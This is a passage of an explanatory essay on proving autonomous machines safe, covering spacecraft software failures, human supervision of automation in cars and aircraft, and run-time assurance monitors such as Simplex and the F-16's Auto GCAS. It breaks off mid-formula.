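In April 2005 NASA's DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) tried to approach a satellite without help from the ground, which could not send it commands. Whenever DART's estimate of its position and velocity differed too much from its measurements, its software discarded the estimate and restarted from the satellite navigation receiver. In simulations before the flight, the receiver had measured velocity perfectly, but in flight its reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. Each new estimate therefore soon drifted away from the measurements, and the software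 reset roughly every three minutes. The resulting manoeuvres wasted propellant, and 11 hours into a 24-hour mission DART ran into the satellite at 1.5 metres per second. The collision-avoidance function offered no protection because it used the same navigation data, which placed DART 130 metres away and retreating.

Hakuto-R, a Moon lander built by the Japanese company ispace, crashed in April 2023 after its software rejected a correct altimeter reading. As the lander crossed the rim of a crater, the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres, and the altimeter reported a sudden increase in height. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the altimeter from then on. When the software's estimate of height reached zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until its propellant ran out, and then fell. A fall from that height on the Moon ends at about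 127 metres per second. ispace had changed the landing site after the main design review, and its simulations didn't adequately cover the terrain on the new approach.

The right response to a conflicting sensor reading was to reject it on DART but accept it on Hakuto-R. In either case, a third, independent measurement could have shown whether the sensor was right. DART could also have backed away from the satellite after repeated disagreement, an option that a lander low on fuel does not have.

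Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for taking astronauts to the space station, first flew in December 2019 with nobody aboard. According to NASA, the rocket sets the correct time during the final countdown, but Starliner copied the time before then. Its clock was therefore about 11 hours wrong, and it did not carry out the correct manoeuvres after separating from the rocket. Radio interference made it harder for controllers to step in. Starliner used so much propellant that it could not reach the station, and it landed two days after launch.

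Because of the error, engineers reviewed the rest of the software during the flight. They found a second mistake, this one in the sequence that separates the crew capsule from the service module behind it, and corrected it before re-entry. That mistake could have caused the service module to hit the capsule.

Boeing had tested the mission in segments because a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. The segment that included the rocket ended at separation, just before the clock error would have had any effect. Some of the 61 resulting corrective actions called for end-to-end tests with simulators close enough to the real craft to reveal such problems. NASA also committed to improving its own independent verification, which had missed both errors.

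In all five cases, if the likely explanation for Mars Polar Lander is right, engineers could have tested for the fault on the ground. Without reproducing the flight, they could have used the right trajectory, the right wiring, a realistic receiver, a longer run or a map of the crater. This looks easier in hindsight than it was. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board notes that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of potential failures. Still, an approver can ask a developer to list the tests it left out, the assumption that replaces each one and the evidence for that assumption.

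### Bringing Starliner home empty

Starliner completed a second uncrewed test in 2022, and in June 2024 carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As it approached the station, five thrusters in the service module failed. The capsule could no longer move forward, and its control of pitch and yaw deteriorated. SpaceQ (2026) reports that troubleshooting in flight recovered four of the five, which allowed the craft to dock. Investigators later approved of this decision, since retreating or returning to Earth immediately could have made the thruster problems worse.

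NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should come home in the same craft. The most probable explanation was that propellant had partly vaporised in the thrusters and that Teflon parts in their valves had deformed and restricted the flow. Seven of the service module's eight helium manifolds, which pressurise the propulsion system, also leaked during the mission. The system for the deorbit burn, which slows the craft so that it leaves orbit, lacked the two-fault tolerance NASA required. That flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before launch.

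After weeks of analysis and ground tests, NASA chose to bring Starliner back without its crew. In September 2024 the craft undocked, left orbit and landed by itself. Wilmore and Williams stayed until March 2025 and returned in a SpaceX Crew Dragon capsule.

Starliner's safe landing does not show that NASA was too cautious in returning it without a crew, because one landing is very little evidence about the risk. A thruster on the crew capsule failed during the descent. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the investigators' finding that losing the one remaining thruster for that axis "would have resulted in a loss of crew". NASA could use a vehicle it doubted without putting anyone in it because Starliner could fly without a pilot.

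The same investigation's 312-page report, which NASA published in February 2026, shows how hard the decision was to reach. Some of those involved felt they had to prove the craft unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. This is the bias that Leveson warned about in safety cases. Others described optimistic presentations that sounded like lobbying, and one compared disagreeing to "pushing a rock uphill".

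Tests before the 2019 flight showed that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for, and thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights. The Space Review reports that NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem. For 41 months of the five years before that flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date, which left little time for a long investigation.

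The report lists three root causes: NASA's hands-off oversight early in the programme, weak systems engineering at Boeing, and a culture in which NASA accepted more risk because it wanted two crew transport companies. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026), the hands-off approach left the agency without the knowledge to certify the craft confidently. The requirement for two-fault tolerance was sound, but it offered no protection because no one had checked that the design met it. NASA has since put the flight in its most serious class of mishap.

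Boeing is redesigning or replacing valves in Starliner's thrusters. The next flight will carry no crew and will exercise the thrusters thoroughly on the way to the station (Spaceflight Now, *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year*, 2026). As of late October, launch was planned for January 2027 (Emily B, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, 2026). If the flight goes well, astronauts could fly again in mid-2028.

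### Docking, and destroying a stray rocket

Automatic docking has a much better record than these cases suggest. Two uncrewed Soviet spacecraft made the first automatic docking in 1967, Russian Progress cargo ships have docked automatically since 1978, and SpaceX's Crew Dragon has done so since 2019. One of the worst docking collisions happened in 1997, when a Progress hit the Mir station while a cosmonaut was steering it by remote control.

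Docking suits automation because the craft can usually stop. It approaches slowly along a narrow corridor, pauses at set distances while controllers check its condition, and backs away to try again if its position or speed goes outside the limits. The station also carries reflectors or other targets in known positions, which give the sensors something predictable to measure. In the final minutes of a Moon landing, the craft can't pause or back away to try again, and it has no such targets to measure.

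A rocket that strays towards a town after launch has to be destroyed within seconds. Traditionally, a safety officer followed the rocket on tracking screens and, if it strayed, sent a radio command to explosive charges on board. This method depends on the ground equipment as well as the rocket. In May 2017, officers ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after losing its tracking data. The company later found that the rocket had been working properly and that a contractor had misconfigured ground equipment.

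In autonomous flight termination, a computer on the rocket decides whether to end the flight. It compares position and velocity from satellite navigation and inertial sensors with rules that people fixed before the launch, and it does not learn or change during the flight. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017. Ariane 501 had a simpler automatic device, and ESA (1996) confirmed that it correctly destroyed the rocket when the links between the boosters and the core stage broke.

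Many of the rules concern the impact point, the place where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the impact point could move towards a town at 2 kilometres per second, the system needs one second to react, and debris could scatter up to 5 kilometres. The limit line must then be at least 7 kilometres from the town. If the impact point crosses the line, the system fires the charges.

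Other rules cover missing data. Engineers calculate how soon a rocket in a given phase of flight could endanger someone if it turned in the worst direction. If the computer receives no valid position for that long, it ends the flight. The safe state is a destroyed rocket over empty sea, and the system can nearly always reach that state. Hakuto-R's software also had a rule for readings it did not trust, but following that rule did not lead to a safe state.

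Testing the rules is easier than testing a landing because the inputs are positions, speeds and times, which a computer on the ground can supply. Engineers simulate many normal flights, with different winds and engine performance, to check that the rules never destroy a good rocket. They also simulate engine failures and wrong turns to check that the rules catch them in time. The launch range's safety authority reviews the rules for each mission. Before relying on the onboard computers, developers also flew them on rockets without letting them act, and compared their decisions with those of the human officers.

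For launches where a failure could endanger many people, the FAA requires the hardware to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Demonstrating this directly would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, by the rule of three, so developers rely mainly on duplicating parts and testing each part under vibration, heat and cold.

A correct decision also has to have the intended effect. When SpaceX's first complete Starship went out of control in April 2023, the onboard system fired its destruct charges, but the rocket held together for roughly 40 seconds more. The rules had worked, but the charges took longer than expected to break up such a large rocket. SpaceX had to strengthen the system and requalify it before the next flight.

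### Driving on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used its AutoNav self-driving software for 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it drove in its first Martian year. AutoNav builds a height map from camera images, compares several possible paths and estimates how far the rover would tilt on each one and whether its underside would clear the rocks. The rover's top speed is about 120 metres an hour, and it can stop and wait for instructions if it finds no acceptable path. Stopping doesn't remove the danger of sand, though. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never drove out.

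AutoNav can't see far ahead, so people on Earth normally plan the overall route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For two drives in December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave this job to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

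The engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands were compatible with the flight software and to predict hazards on the route. They also reviewed the plans themselves, with ground-level photographs that Claude had not received. These showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the engineers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

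These drives show that a general-purpose model can produce a usable plan, but they provide very little evidence about how often it would produce a bad one. Two successes in two attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. The confidence to send the commands came from the checks and from AutoNav's ability to steer around obstacles between waypoints. The model planned on Earth, where people had time to correct it, and never controlled the rover directly.

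According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude will halve route planning time. How much time they can safely save depends on the review, because a simulation can check a route only against the terrain data it contains.

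## Can a human supervisor make up for missing proof?

JPL's engineers could check Claude's route before Perseverance moved. Developers who can't yet show that a machine is safe often propose a harder kind of supervision, in which a person watches the machine act and takes over if it makes a mistake. This reduces the risk only if the person notices the mistake in time to correct it.

Suppose a machine makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches nine out of ten. One error then gets through every 10,000 hours. The developer improves the machine until it errs once in 10,000 hours, or about once in five years of full-time work. If the supervisor now catches only half of the errors, one gets through every 20,000 hours. The machine makes a tenth as many errors as before, but the rate of uncaught errors has only halved.

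### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote *Ironies of Automation* (1983) mainly about industrial process plants. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

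Physical control skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. Yet a takeover usually happens because something is wrong, and so requires more skill than normal operation. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. In plants with manual control, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over at once has very little information to act on.

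Human supervisors also have difficulty keeping watch. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

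Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. She also reported a concern that the first supervisors were relying on skills they had gained as manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

### Attention in partly automated cars

Partially automated cars test human supervision on a large scale, since the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must keep watching the road. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a later study of the same system, in which one of three groups was distracted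 more than 30% of the time while using it.

Reminders to pay attention are of limited help. In an IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 19,300 kilometres with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every 5 kilometres (Malay Mail, 2024). They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. A driver can do that without knowing what is happening on the road.

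Some drivers also misunderstand their role. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, an IIHS survey of about 600 owners who regularly used partial automation, concluded that many trusted it too much. The Tesla study was small. These studies also cover ordinary owners, so a trained test operator might do better. But *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of how distraction and hazards affect takeovers, cites evidence that long passive monitoring reduces vigilance, slows reactions and raises the risk of a crash when the automation fails.

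### How far a car travels during a takeover

Takeover time usually means the time from an alert to the driver's first deliberate use of the brake or steering wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites an analysis of 520 takeovers that averaged 2.72 seconds. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, where they had more to understand.

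At 40 kilometres an hour, a car covers 11.1 metres each second. The table divides a 2.7-second takeover into steps whose durations are invented, and adds hard braking.

| Step | Time (seconds) | Distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| Look at the road and understand the situation | 1.2 | 13.3 |
| Decide what to do | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Move a foot to the brake and press it | 0.6 | 6.7 |
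| Brake to a stop | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Total | 4.3 | 38.8 |

If a child runs into the road 25 metres ahead at the moment of the alert, the car will reach the child before the driver touches the brake. In carmakers' reports of 1,143 takeovers, the average response time was only 1.14 seconds, and with that response time the car would stop in about 21 metres. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the difference between real cars and simulators. Drivers in the real cars may also have been watching the road more closely than typical simulator volunteers.

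Designers can't rely on the average, because some drivers take much longer than most. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse when the warning comes far too early, partly because drivers may take it for a false alarm.

A supervisor can respond quickly but badly. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of alerts that use smells and sounds, points out that an alert may attract attention but leave too little time to understand the situation, and that a quick movement of the controls may still produce a poor manoeuvre. A more basic limitation is that takeover times are measured from an alert, so they don't cover cases where the machine fails to detect its own mistake and gives no alert.

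### Tempe, March 2018

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, gave its operator almost no warning. In the last seconds before the crash, the car was driving at about 44 miles an hour while Herzberg pushed a bicycle across the road, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
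|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software keeps changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the car prepares to slow gradually |
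| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms. During that second, the design relied on the operator to see the danger and take over, but the car did not alert her to the emergency.

The operator streamed a video on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That is enough time for someone already watching the road, but not by a wide margin.

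The board found that the probable cause was mainly her failure to watch the road, but it also blamed Uber's safety culture. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The report describes her inattention as a typical effect of automation complacency, which gets worse as failures become rarer. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, leaving the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency.

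### Air France 447, June 2009

The crew of Air France 447 had a clear warning and more time, but they never understood what was wrong. According to the 2012 final report by the French accident investigation bureau, BEA, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at about 35,000 feet, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measurements no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected.

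One copilot took the controls and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other said, "we've lost the speeds". The aircraft's computers had detected the conflict between the measurements, but the display showed only its consequences. Neither copilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it.

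The aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The captain returned after about a minute and a half, when it was probably too late to recover. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, and all 228 people on board died.

The stall warning became misleading. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he apparently reacted by pulling the nose up.

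These copilots were qualified, but neither had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. Bainbridge had described a similar problem 26 years earlier. BEA investigators studied other losses of airspeed readings in cruise and found that those crews also tended not to apply the emergency procedure. Because the earlier flights had not strayed far from their paths, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk under control.

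The safety assessment had classed the loss of airspeed as "major", on the assumption that pilots would diagnose it quickly. Boeing made a similar assumption about MCAS on the 737 MAX. BEA investigators noted that ordinary simulator exercises follow largely familiar scenarios and so leave out the startle effect, which makes them a poor test of such assumptions.

### Flying with one pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed this idea for EASA in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* and concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that it would be as safe as flying with two pilots. The finding is their own and does not bind the agency. It also doesn't establish that the idea is unsafe, especially as the manufacturers had not given them details of all the planned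 systems.

The researchers' reasons show how much the second pilot does besides handling the controls.

- A simulation study suggested that a colleague notices an incapacitated pilot after 90 seconds on average. Existing sensors can't do this as reliably, especially when the signs are subtle.
- Two pilots check each other's actions, and the researchers found no technology or procedure that fully replaces this.
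- A pilot who has just woken may be groggy for up to 35 minutes. The project's own simulator tests found no effect on performance, but they involved few pilots.
- Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, while the tests assumed periods alone of 150 minutes.

A person on board therefore cannot always help. The captain of Air France 447 was only a short walk from the cockpit, and a pilot waking from deep sleep would probably need longer than he did to become useful.

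AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that EASA would need more research and new technology before it could recommend single-pilot operations. The agency had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

### Matching the supervisor to the machine

People can supervise a machine in several ways, which differ mainly in how much time they give the person.

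| Form of supervision | Time the person needs | Where it can work | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous supervision | One to three seconds if attentive | Low speeds, short shifts and room to stop | Sudden errors, or long periods when nothing happens |
| Approval of each plan | Minutes to hours | Machines that can wait, in surroundings that change slowly | Busy streets, where the plan is soon out of date |
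| Remote assistance | Seconds to minutes | Machines already stopped in a safe place | Moving traffic, or many requests at once |
| Stop button | One to three seconds for someone nearby who is watching | Slow machines that are safe when stopped | Machines that fall over or block a fast road |

The hospital robot from the section on safety cases travels at 1 metre per second and needs half a metre to brake. If a nurse takes 2.7 seconds to press the stop button, the robot travels 3.2 metres before it stops. The nurse could therefore prevent a collision with a bed at the far end of the corridor, but not with a patient who steps out of a doorway 1 metre ahead. For Digit, a stop button offers little protection against a fall, because a falling robot reaches the floor in about a second.

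Whether an action can be undone matters as much as speed. If a warehouse robot puts a tote on the wrong conveyor, someone can move it an hour later. If a robot pours hot water over someone's hand, nobody can undo the burn, so a person would have to approve the pour beforehand.

In remote assistance, unlike remote driving, the car's own software keeps control while a person answers questions sent by the car. The assistant has time to think if the car can wait safely, but sees only what the car transmits and can give a wrong answer, which the car acted on in the Austin school bus case.

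Workload is another limit, as Waymo's cars showed during the San Francisco power cut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 cars each request help once an hour, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. Twelve assistants can handle 1,440 requests an hour, so they can keep up. If a power cut makes every car request help after every six minutes of driving, the assistants can still handle only 1,440 requests an hour. Each car then gets an answer about every 42 minutes and spends about 36 of those minutes waiting. A company that staffs for an average day will have too few assistants when all its cars need help at once.

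Bainbridge proposed a similar division for industrial plants. Operators can shut a process down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the cost of failure is unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process. (The next section covers automatic overrides.)

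### When supervision does help

The best case for human supervisors comes from Waymo's early testing. In 2020 the company published a record of about 6.1 million miles its cars had driven in Arizona with trained operators at the wheel. Whenever an operator took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done otherwise. The record included 18 actual collisions or contacts, most of them minor, and 29 more that occurred only in simulation. If the simulations were right, the operators prevented about 60% of the total.

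That is one prevented contact every 210,000 miles. At 25 miles an hour, a full-time operator would prevent one about every four years. The operators' success is evidence against the idea that people can't supervise a machine that rarely fails. But they also took over many times when, in simulation, the car would have hit nothing, so their work was probably less monotonous than that rate implies.

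Uber's changes after the crash in Tempe show what effective supervision requires. The company put two operators back in each car and made the one in the driver's seat responsible only for watching the road and taking over. It added training on distraction and emergency manoeuvres. A new camera system alerted operators when they looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that isn't possible, practice in a simulator. For cars, IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* suggests leaving the automation on when the driver steers, as Ford's and Nissan's systems do.

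An approver should still ask for evidence that the supervisors are effective. By the rule of three, supervisors must catch about 30 staged errors in a row to show that they miss fewer than one dangerous error in ten. A developer can stage these errors on a test track, but supervisors who expect an error will probably perform better than they would during routine work. Adding artificial errors to routine work would be more realistic, but Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting the system.

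Supervised driving can help a developer find faults and collect evidence at an acceptable risk, but the crash record reflects the machine and the supervisor together. Before letting the machine drive unsupervised, the approver has to count every crash the supervisor prevented as a failure of the machine, as Waymo did when it simulated what its cars would have done alone.

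## Can a simple safety layer keep a complex controller safe?

The automatic response to a fast failure can't depend on the machine's main controller, which may be the very part that nobody has managed to verify. Run-time assurance adds a much simpler system that monitors the main controller and overrides it before the machine crosses a safety limit. It repeats three steps many times a second:

1. The main controller proposes an action. This controller can be a neural network, complicated conventional software or a person.
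2. A monitor predicts where the action would put the machine a moment later, and checks whether a simple backup, such as braking, could still keep it within the limits from there.
3. If so, the machine carries out the action. If not, the backup takes over.

The second step has to look ahead because a violation can become unavoidable before the machine has broken any limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. If the machine starts in a state from which the backup can save it, and the monitor allows only actions that lead to another such state, the backup can always save it, however the main controller works.

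Developers therefore have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch to a high standard, but not the main controller. They also don't have to repeat that work when they change the main controller, which would help a robotaxi company that updates its software every few weeks. Hobbs and colleagues caution that developers who use run-time assurance still need some confidence in the main controller.

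### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed this arrangement in the mid-1990s and called it the Simplex architecture. Sha (2008) explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* using two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is unverified and a slow one that is proven correct. The fast program runs first and may rearrange the items, but can't add, change or delete any. A checker then reads through the result once to confirm it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always correct.

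This works because checking a result can be much easier than producing it, as with sorting a list. A monitor often can't tell whether a steering command is the right one, so Simplex instead checks whether the machine could still recover after carrying it out. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the range of flight conditions in which the second controller can keep it stable.

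Sha says designers must verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it keeps working through every fault they have planned for. NASA's DART spacecraft lacked this separation because its collision avoidance used the same faulty navigation data as the main software.

In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, the first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. A 2021 revision dropped "unmanned" from the title and allowed for designs that adjust a command instead of switching to a backup. The standard also covers aircraft with several backups, which can conflict. For example, an aircraft might be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that addresses the more critical threat first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft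 may cross the airspace boundary while climbing.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The best-documented success is a system for fighter jets in which the pilot is the unverified controller. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that six different warning systems had not changed the F-16's accident rate. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and many warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

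The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in September 2014, takes control instead. It uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft, then looks up the terrain ahead on a stored map. It constantly calculates the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. When that path, with a safety buffer, is about to touch the highest ground ahead, the system flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

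In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. His jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, saw the dive and radioed three times for him to recover. At about the third call, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor was supervising attentively and recognised the danger in time, but he could intervene only by radio, which was no help while the student was unconscious.

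In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (2011) ranked the system's requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Unexpectedly, this puts avoiding nuisance above recovering the aircraft. One pilot had said that a single false takeover would probably make pilots turn the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

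In 1995, researchers studied when pilots would find an automatic takeover a nuisance. They had pilots fly towards the ground at many speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, then measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would have scraped the ground. They settled on 1.5 seconds as the limit. If the system takes over with less time than that left, it doesn't interrupt an alert pilot, who would already have pulled up. Burns said the designers had the system act even later, with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. At 400 knots a jet covers about 50 metres in a quarter of a second, so this leaves little room for errors in the map or the aircraft's position.

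Auto GCAS also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or if a system it depends on has failed. Without that last rule, a faulty navigation unit could cause Auto GCAS to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller buffers for low flying or switch the system off. These exceptions helped pilots accept the system, but each one leaves some flying unprotected.

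Test crews flew more than 2,000 automatic recoveries before Auto GCAS entered service, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, with figures from about 2019, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, and states that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from ground collisions. The individual saves are convincing, and the Air Force has released the cockpit video of the one over Arizona. The 98% is harder to judge, because a count of saves doesn't include the crashes the system failed to prevent. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will also install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

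Auto GCAS has an unusually easy problem to solve, because the ground doesn't move, a map can show where it is, and a fighter can pull up very hard to avoid it. Autopilots in light aircraft generally command less than 2g, so they would have to act earlier and interfere more. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports on 53 test flights of a version for light aircraft that could choose among several escape paths. It rarely interfered, and it avoided the terrain in re-creations of past crashes, but the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software.

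### How much distance a robot arm needs

For a robot arm near people, the limit is usually a distance. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 introduced a formula for it in 2016, and ISO 10218:2025, the safety standard for industrial robots, now includes that material. The robot must slow down or stop before the gap between it and a person falls below the protective separation distance S:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

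In the example below, an arm moves towards a person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and needs another 0.3 seconds to stop. The person moves at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the specification assumes when nobody measures it. The other values are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 |
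| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.85 |
| Z_d | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.10 |
| Z_r | Possible error in the robot's own position | 0.02 |
| S | Protective separation distance | 1.86 |

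The last three terms make up more than half of the distance and don't depend on the robot's speed. If the arm moved at half the speed and stopped in half the time, S would fall only to 1.46 metres. A better sensor that reduced C to 0.20 metres would lower S to 1.21 metres with the arm at full speed.

This industrial standard does not cover the hospital robot from the section on safety cases, but applying its formula reveals a weakness in the developer's calculation. The developer assumed that people walk at 1.2 metres per second and concluded that the robot had to detect them from 2.36 metres. At 1.6 metres per second, the distance is 2.88 metres. The scanner had detected every dummy from 3 metres, which leaves 12 centimetres for outstretched arms and all measurement errors.

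### Braking before the last moment

A monitor that only switches between two controllers acts abruptly. A car might drive at full speed until the last possible moment and then brake as hard as it can. Near the limit, control can also flip back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out parts and alarms passengers. Auto GCAS avoids the flipping by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear. Another solution is a control barrier function, which lets the monitor make small corrections early.

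Consider a car that approaches a wall at speed v, with distance d remaining and maximum braking b. It needs v²/2b to stop, so its safety margin is

h = d − v²/2b

The car can still stop as long as h is not negative. The control barrier condition limits how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin h may shrink at a rate of at most α times its current value. When the margin is large, the car can use it up quickly, but the permitted rate falls to zero as h does, so h never becomes negative.

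For this car, the condition works out to a limit on its acceleration a:

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

The limits below are for a speed of 10 metres per second, maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared and α = 0.5.

| Distance to the wall (metres) | Margin h (metres) | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | Accelerate at up to 5 m/s² |
| 30 | 20 | Hold its speed, but not accelerate |
| 20 | 10 | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
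| 10 | 0 | Brake at the full 5 m/s² |

If the main controller proposes an action within the limit, the car takes it. Otherwise, the monitor picks the permitted action closest to the proposal. A larger α would delay the first correction and make the braking sharper. Full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is zero or more, so the monitor always has a permitted action. For a complicated machine, the hard part is finding a function h that guarantees this. Hobbs and colleagues note that the standard methods don't scale well to complex machines and often produce a safe region much smaller than the real one, which restricts the machine more than necessary.

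### Following another car

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a version for roads called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It turns rules of careful driving into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

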